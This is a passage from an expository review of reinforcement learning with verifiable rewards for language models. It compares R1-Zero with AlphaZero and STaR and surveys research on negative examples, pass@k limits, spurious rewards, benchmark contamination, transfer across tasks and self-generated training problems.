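| Filtering with clipped updates | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without all-right and all-wrong questions | 56.4% | 28.5% |

On the Qwen model, plain filtering achieved 88% of GRPO's gain over the starting model. Adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping, while still training only on correct responses, raised this to 99%. Adding the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain filtering.

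The results for REINFORCE show that penalties can do harm. With rewards of +1 and −1, a question whose sampled responses are all wrong contributes only negative weights, which make those responses less likely without indicating which response should replace them. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four responses will be all wrong. Removing questions with all-wrong groups improved REINFORCE substantially, whereas dividing by the standard deviation had little effect. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE largely because it gives all-wrong groups zero weight, which makes it behave more like filtering.

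Penalties for wrong answers seemed to help in longer runs. Filtering improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 rounds of sampling, but the policy's responses quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook filtering. Training only on successes keeps making the policy's preferred solutions more likely, even when every response in a group is already correct. At 4,096 responses per round, filtering lost its lead after roughly 400,000 to 800,000 responses. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million, so a small difference in how well a method preserves variety could have mattered much more there.

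### Where negative examples mattered more

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, found a larger role for penalties on a different task. They trained language models to verify code. The model reads two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test, and must identify that one without running any of them. The researchers had already run the programs, so code could score each choice as right or wrong.

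Researchers compared full GRPO with versions that each lacked one component. Filtering, the version without negative examples, lowered the rate at which models chose the right program by about 12.6 percentage points at all three sizes tested (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). The smallest model trained this way scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% for random guessing. When models had to rank all the programs, the loss grew with model size, from 7.2 points for the smallest to 10.8 for the largest, on a scale where 0 is an uninformative order and 100 a perfect one. Filtering also became less stable in larger models, and its training reward levelled off or fell while GRPO's kept rising.

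Guessing may explain part of the difference from mathematics. Picking one of three programs at random succeeds a third of the time, far more often than guessing a numerical answer does. GRPO reinforces lucky guesses, as filtering does, but it also makes failed guesses less likely, so the errors cancel more quickly when samples are limited.

Online sampling mattered less for larger models. The researchers compared GRPO with direct preference optimization, which used a fixed set of right and wrong responses. With the fixed set, the smallest model scored 23.3 points lower than with GRPO, but the largest scored only 6.7 points lower, and training the largest this way was about five times cheaper. The smallest model's gap was partly due to a breakdown in its output, since only 43% of its responses contained an answer the program could read.

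### Three systems side by side

AlphaZero, STaR and R1-Zero all learned from the result of a whole attempt, as computed by code, but their methods differed.

| | AlphaZero | STaR | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | result of the game | answer matches the key | answer matches or tests pass, plus format |
| Search during training | Monte Carlo tree search | none | none |
| Value network | yes, trained on results | none | none |
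| Effect of a failed attempt | lowers the value estimates | discarded, then one retry with a hint | makes the response less likely |
| Source of new attempts | latest weights | model from the previous round | latest weights, refreshed every 16 updates |
| Start | random weights | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters |

R1-Zero's closest relative is AlphaGo's second stage, which also started from a network trained on human data and used no search. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, adds the group average, clipping and a penalty for moving away from a reference model to that approach. R1-Zero lacked the search and the value network that made AlphaZero's single reward per game so informative. Compared with STaR, it added only negative weights, more samples and more frequent updates.

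DeepSeek set some of these additions so loosely that they can have had little effect. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, $\varepsilon$ was 10, so a token with a positive advantage could become eleven times as likely before clipping applied, and there was no lower limit. The weight on the reference penalty was 0.001 for both models, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

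### Scale and the length of reasoning

The amount of training might explain more than the update rule does. Model size and the length of each attempt grew far more than the number of attempts. R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses are about as many as the games in AlphaGo Zero's first run, and roughly seven times what ReST-EM sampled for MATH over three rounds. DeepSeek's 2024 experiments limited each response to 1,024 tokens and those of Xiong and colleagues to 4,096, while R1-Zero's limit eventually reached 65,536.

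Longer responses give a model more computation per question and room to check a result or abandon an approach. An outcome reward gives full credit to a response that makes a mistake and then corrects it, while the polished human solutions used for imitation training contain few examples of such corrections. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when the team doubled the limit on response length, which suggests that the old limit had been holding it back, although this was a single run with no comparison run at the old limit.

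GRPO may have made long responses easier to learn. In PPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is part of the reward at every token, so it adds up over a response, and Guo and colleagues point out that this may implicitly penalise length. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. GRPO could also have encouraged needlessly long wrong answers. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.00058 per token if it runs to 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that if it runs to 10,000. This favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. The formula printed for R1-Zero does not include this division, so it is unclear whether the effect contributed to its growing responses.

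The 2026 experiments on code verifiers are a more controlled test of length. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the same starting models for the same number of updates and changed only the limit on reasoning length.

| Limit on reasoning during training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| about 8,000 tokens | 42.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% |
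| about 16,000 tokens | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

Raising the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens added 6.6 points for the smallest model and 17.9 for the largest. For the largest model, this gain was bigger than that from either negative examples or online sampling, though each update took more than four times as much compute. The models had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment measures how much they gained from the higher limit and doesn't show how such reasoning first arises.

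The evidence thus supports length and scale more than the update rule, but small experiments may underestimate how much the update rule matters. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that recent studies of how reinforcement learning scales discard about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of every run. If results that early predict final results poorly, a ranking of algorithms from short runs on small models may not hold for a model like R1-Zero. Havrilla and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues made their comparisons on models of at most 13 billion parameters, and neither group tested whether filtering could have sustained 10,400 training steps with responses tens of thousands of tokens long.

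## How much the pretrained model contributes

AlphaZero began with random weights, whereas R1-Zero began with a pretrained model that already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers only to the missing supervised stage. Coded rewards may therefore have started to work on open text because models could now find correct solutions by random sampling. A stronger claim is that training adds no new solutions and only increases the frequency of those the model could already produce.

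### The chance of a first success

A policy gradient needs at least one correct response to reinforce. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses per question, about 5.3 million in all. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of 16 independent responses is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance of success per response | At least one success in 16 | Expected successes in 5.3 million |
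|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 265,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 530 |
| $10^{-47}$ | about $10^{-46}$ | about $10^{-40}$ |

The last row describes an untrained network that has to produce one particular ten-token answer and draws each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of success is $(1/50{,}000)^{10}$, which is too small for any amount of computing power to overcome. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because every finished game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random.

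Pretraining moves a problem out of the last row, but it has to raise the success rate enough for training to start. GPT-2 was also pretrained, but STaR could not get started with it, even on addition. Small improvements in a weak policy matter a great deal. Raising the success rate from 0.01% to 1% raises the share of groups with at least one success from 0.16% to 15%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call the head start from pretraining a double-edged sword. It steers sampling towards sensible text, so some responses receive a reward. But responses that differ greatly from what the base model would write are usually nonsense and receive no reward, so training seldom finds a new approach.

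### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues tested the stronger claim by giving base models many attempts at each problem. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

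For mathematics, the researchers mostly compared models that other groups had trained with GRPO with the base models they started from, which were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems and on mathematics problems that include images as the number of attempts grew.

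The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the last training step, the model could no longer solve about 43 test problems that the base model could solve in 256 attempts. This loss grew with training, and it was not present from the start on every benchmark. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems.

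On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved all 19 and four more. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Distillation, which here means fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. A model of that size can evidently learn to solve more problems than it had learned to solve through reinforcement learning on its own samples.

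### From pass@k to ability

Three premises lead from these curves to the conclusion that training adds no new ability:

1. A model can solve a problem if at least one of a few hundred attempts succeeds.
2. An attempt that reaches the right answer got there by valid reasoning.
3. The training runs in the study are typical of what RLVR can do.

If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model that gives every token some probability will solve every problem given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. But someone without an answer key has no sure way to tell which of 256 answers is right. Raising a model's success rate from 1% to 90% barely changes its score on this measure, yet for most users it turns a model that can't do a task into one that can.

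Failing a problem in all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, either. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that after 256 failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A problem that a model solves 0.5% of the time will go unsolved in 28% of such tests. So for some of the problems a model "loses" or "gains", its success rate has only changed from one small value to another.

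Lucky guesses are a serious concern on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these, and the researchers could judge its solutions to six. For five of those six, at least one solution was valid. The trained model had at least one valid solution for four out of six. On GSM8K, the researchers found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved.

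Even a careful reader can judge a model's reasoning sound when it contains errors. Yue and colleagues print a correct solution by the base model to an AIME problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The model first gets a negative number of residents, notes that this is impossible, and starts again. Its third attempt sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73.

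Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the curves also crossed on programming problems, where programs seldom pass a full test suite by luck. The premise about typical runs is weaker, because the researchers' longest reported run lasted 450 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on a 671-billion-parameter model. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

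### How rare solutions disappear

Training can make some correct solutions less likely, even though it rewards correct answers. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to small groups of sampled answers. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and make the policy's output less varied. The rare solution can become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it.

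Zhou's remedy samples eight responses to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, training drops the reward term for that problem and penalises the policy for moving away from the base model's responses. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved on ordinary GRPO in both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved in 256 attempts. The result suggests that some of the narrowing is an avoidable side effect. Zhou claims only to preserve solutions the base model already has, and the result doesn't show that training can find new ones.

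### Longer training and a little teaching

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, is the best-known reply on the length of training. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. Control must matter as well as length, because the share of problems that Yue and colleagues' model solved within 256 attempts kept falling as training went on.

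Cai and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training each of five models in three rounds. In each round, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems written by a teacher model, and finished with ordinary GRPO. The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

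| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With teacher and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

With the curriculum, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. They also failed 38 that the starting models had solved. The teacher supplied at most 103 solutions per model over all three rounds, far fewer than in ordinary distillation. Because these solutions came from outside the model, the gain is not evidence that a programmatic reward alone can add new solutions. The researchers did not report a run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement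 learning, which would have separated the two contributions.

Ordinary GRPO used no teacher and still raised pass@256 in three of the five models. Qwen3-8B gained 14 points, which seems to contradict the claim that training only reweights answers the model could already produce. However, the starting scores look suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned from a stronger model's long reasoning, yet it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.0%. A tight limit on response length could explain this, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

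### Training on a single problem

If a model can already produce most of its solutions before reinforcement learning, very little training data should be enough to bring them out. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem each, sampling 1,024 responses to it at every step. Training on one of these problems raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

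Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked well too, although it could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model learned to match the key within 100 training steps, but its accuracy on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that. Almost every problem the researchers tried raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more, except ones so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

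Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from better-formatted answers. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain from training on some single examples, and on the full set, to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. They also trained the model with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages varied output, and its MATH-500 score rose by 27.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that needs no training.

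### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewards that were uninformative or wrong. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five different rewards.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
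| Wrong answer | it matches a wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. One candidate is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's responses included such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the uninformative or wrong rewards, the share with code was about 90% or higher. This increase explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of responses with code had stayed the same, always writing code would have raised the model's score by 11.5 points to 60.9%, which is about half the gain from random rewards.

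Updates from a random reward should cancel out on average, so it is also unclear how such a reward can favour any habit. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further upward update once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but downward updates still stop at 0.72. Random rewards can therefore make common tokens more common.

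Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a family of open models from Ai2, gained little from the random and wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Shao and colleagues conclude that the effect of these rewards depends on what a model learned in pretraining. They cite work suggesting that training at the scale of open projects brings out abilities the base model already has, including a study by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) of reasoning habits such as checking and backtracking.

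### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the Qwen models had memorised MATH-500. When given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a May 2025 test that came out after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

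They then trained on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that strong mathematical ability does not explain why Qwen responds to any reward. That conclusion is too strong, because long calculations and competition problems differ in more ways than whether the model has seen them before. For example, writing Python without running it may help a model plan a proof but do little for its long division.

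Results on newer tests fit the contamination explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, training with rewards other than answer correctness changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo.

Memorisation may not be the full explanation, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments, including some in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and even did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. Across 16 paired runs, one version gained more on average, a difference that must come from the models themselves. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists clipping, contamination and the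 strength of the starting model as competing explanations and calls the question open.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a Qwen model learned anything from the reward. Correct rewards still worked best in the original comparison, and only correct rewards helped on the random arithmetic.

### AlphaGo as the closer parallel

R1-Zero is more comparable to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero, because AlphaGo imitated human players before it learned from wins and losses. Reinforcement learning narrowed AlphaGo's play, which may be why its search worked better with the more varied moves suggested by the imitation network. Base models have a similar advantage over models trained with reinforcement learning when they get hundreds of attempts and a checker picks out the correct ones.

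The parallel does not extend to whether the human data was necessary. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and became stronger, because in Go even random play produces wins to learn from. For a language model with random weights, the chance of producing a correct answer is closer to $10^{-47}$. AlphaGo Zero's search could also find good moves that its network rated as unlikely, whereas R1-Zero learned only from responses sampled from its own policy. Havrilla and colleagues had already seen the effect of this limit in smaller models, where the range of questions they could solve stopped growing early in training.

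## One general model in place of one model per game

AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but its developers trained a separate network for each game, so learning Go could not make it worse at chess. A language model uses one set of weights for everything it does. An update that makes a correct algebra solution more likely also changes the weights the model uses to summarise a letter or refuse a dangerous request. The novelty of RLVR may therefore have been that a coded reward could improve a few skills of a general model without damaging the rest.

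### Tülu 3: a coded reward for a finished chat model

The Ai2 team measured both effects in *Tülu 3*, the project that gave RLVR its name. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, fine-tuned them on example responses to about 940,000 prompts, and then applied direct preference optimization to pairs of better and worse responses. This already produced a competent chat model before the team trained it on a coded reward.

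The last stage used 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, 7,473 from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, which an answer matcher scored. The other 14,973 were ordinary requests with an added constraint that code can check, such as a reply of exactly three paragraphs. A response earned 10 if it passed its check and 0 if it failed, with a penalty of 10 if it reached the length limit before finishing. The team used PPO to maximise the average of

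$$v(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $v$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chat model from before this stage. The second term discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter model, a correct response whose log-probability has risen by 20 counts as $10 - 0.05 \times 20$, or 9.

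The table shows scores before and after this stage. IFEval tests the same 25 kinds of constraint that the training prompts used.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (trained) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (trained) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (trained) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
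| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 65.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 78.6 | 79.2 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended chat | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety, six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

On average, the smaller model's scores rose by 2.1 points on the three benchmarks targeted in training and fell by 0.2 on the other nine. Most of the safety loss came from a test that wraps harmful requests in text designed to get around refusals, where the score fell from 69.7 to 62.0. The preference stage had lowered the safety average by more, from 93.1 to 87.2.

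The team preserved the model's other abilities partly by choosing which version to release. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K and 84.8% on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. With a smaller $\beta$, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell.

The 405-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH problems, because it had nearly saturated GSM8K and the instruction prompts had helped little in early runs. Its MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 steps. Almost half of this gain made up for a drop during the preference stage, before which the model had scored 63.4.

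The team also wrote a test with 52 new constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Training with the coded reward improved the 8B model's IFEval score to 82.4, but raised its score on the new test only from 23.9 to 24.3. The new constraints may be harder, but the team suspects that models that do well on IFEval have overfitted to its constraints.

### Lambert's view of the innovation

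In his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert writes that earlier projects either did not scale as DeepSeek-R1 did or gave up overall performance to improve at mathematics or coding. He considers it most important that Tülu 3 rewarded correct answers while maintaining performance on a broad set of tests. The Tülu 3 team acknowledged that others had used such rewards for mathematics alone, and described its contribution as extending them to several skills as part of training a general model.

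The results support this view, but the penalty for drifting, which is meant to preserve general ability, comes almost unchanged from RLHF. Tülu 3 was also an easy test of retention because the coded reward changed the two smaller models so little. R1 changed far more, and its developers followed the reasoning stage with fine-tuning on general data and a final stage that included learned rewards.

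### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

A stronger claim for breadth is that training with a coded reward on some tasks improves performance on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using GRPO with answer matching. They fine-tuned another copy on a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems.

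| Test | Before | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA, science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

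The GRPO model improved on every test. Starting scores near 10% suggest that the base model often failed to answer in the expected format, so the GRPO model probably learned less about planning and conversation than its gains there imply. The 11-point gain in programming is harder to explain by better formatting.

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it disturbs the model less than imitation does. They found that the network's internal activations shifted by 8.5 on mathematics in the GRPO model and by 19.2 in the model trained by imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, yet the GRPO model averaged 53.2 on those tasks and the imitation model averaged 21.1. The size of the shift cannot fully explain that difference in scores.

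The result also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task.

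Training on mathematics and programming seems to improve each of them more than it improves factual knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on either or both gained an average of 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on knowledge-intensive tasks. The comparison used existing models with different starting points, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Still, it fits the small gain in medicine in the table above, since practicing algebra doesn't teach medical facts. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that mathematics-only reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than imitation did but improved them little.

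Pretraining may matter as well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, code and science, whereas results in logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved mainly with training on those subjects themselves. The proposed reason is that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science much better. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped much less on hard tests such as AIME 2024 than on easy ones.

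### How the same training can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues explain both effects by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model's distribution over strategies for a new question $x'$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the strategies that work on that question, and $\mathcal{S}$ the ones that similar training problems rewarded most. After idealised training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

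$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\mathcal{M} \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M} \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')} .$$

Suppose the base model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a question, exhaustive search on 30%, and recall of a known result on 20%. If training rewards algebra and search equally but never rewards recall, the shares become 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. Training has then raised the chance of using a suitable strategy from 30% to 37.5% on a new question that only search can solve, but lowered it from 20% to zero on one that only recall can solve.

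The formula assumes that training runs to completion with almost no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so real models will not follow it exactly. In one test, a language model classified the strategies used in 16 responses per question across 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the Qwen base model to 2.66 after mathematics training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to that question. The base model may still have used those strategies in a larger sample.

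*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers some support for the distinction between choosing and executing. Two models trained on synthetic tasks both improved at mathematics on average. One was better at long mechanical calculation and scored higher on MATH-500, while the other was better at recognising a problem's structure and scored higher on five harder tests. The paper suggests that a preference for structural reasoning transfers to mathematics, but that accurate calculation there still takes mathematical practice.

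### The supply of problems

A Go program produces its own training positions by playing, and the rules score every game, but a language model needs someone to supply questions that code can check. In early experiments, the Tülu 3 team went through the GSM8K training set about 13 times in a run. Lambert writes that RLVR can revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and he considers a deep, varied supply of checkable problems the core of progress.

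Experts can write more training problems. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks raised its scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Four of those benchmarks came out after the team collected the training data. One 20-point gain, on software projects that take several hours, came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one.

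Code can also generate many versions of a hand-designed problem, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides generators for this. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on its games improved the model's scores by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% in a category called cognition, although the model did poorly on the games themselves. Someone still has to write a generator and a checker for each new kind of problem.

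### Absolute Zero: the model proposes the tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. If the program squares a number and subtracts 1, and the input is 7, the output is 48. The solver then gets one of three kinds of question:

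- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input. The checker runs the program on the answer, so −7 is as good as 7.
- Given a description and some input–output pairs, write the program. The checker tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

Before using a proposal, the system checks that the program runs without error, uses no packages on a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. Python then supplies the reference answers, much as the rules of Go determine the result of a game.

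The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate $\bar{r}$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one it completes four times. The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can occasionally complete, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. Self-play in Go, by contrast, keeps the two sides' chances of winning even.

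The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 10.9 points in mathematics and 3.2 in programming, without training on any mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained the same model on 57,000 collected problems, achieved gains of 14.1 and 3.6 points. The self-proposed tasks were therefore a good substitute for collected ones, but did not produce larger gains. Zhao and colleagues' best overall score was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, but it came from a starting model that was already stronger at programming.

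"Zero" here means no collected training problems. Unlike AlphaZero, the model still began with what it had learned from human text. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Qwen models have improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so their gains are weaker evidence that the proposed tasks taught them something new.

### ReSyn: the model writes the checkers

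He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, used a language model to write whole families of problems. Given a keyword such as "path finding", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a Python program that generates problems at five levels of difficulty, phrases each as a question, and checks the answers. In one family, the solver must cross a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, with the smallest possible total:

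| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The best route goes down the left side and along the bottom, for a total of 24. The checker finds this number by computing the lowest total for reaching each cell in turn, so nobody has to supply the answer.

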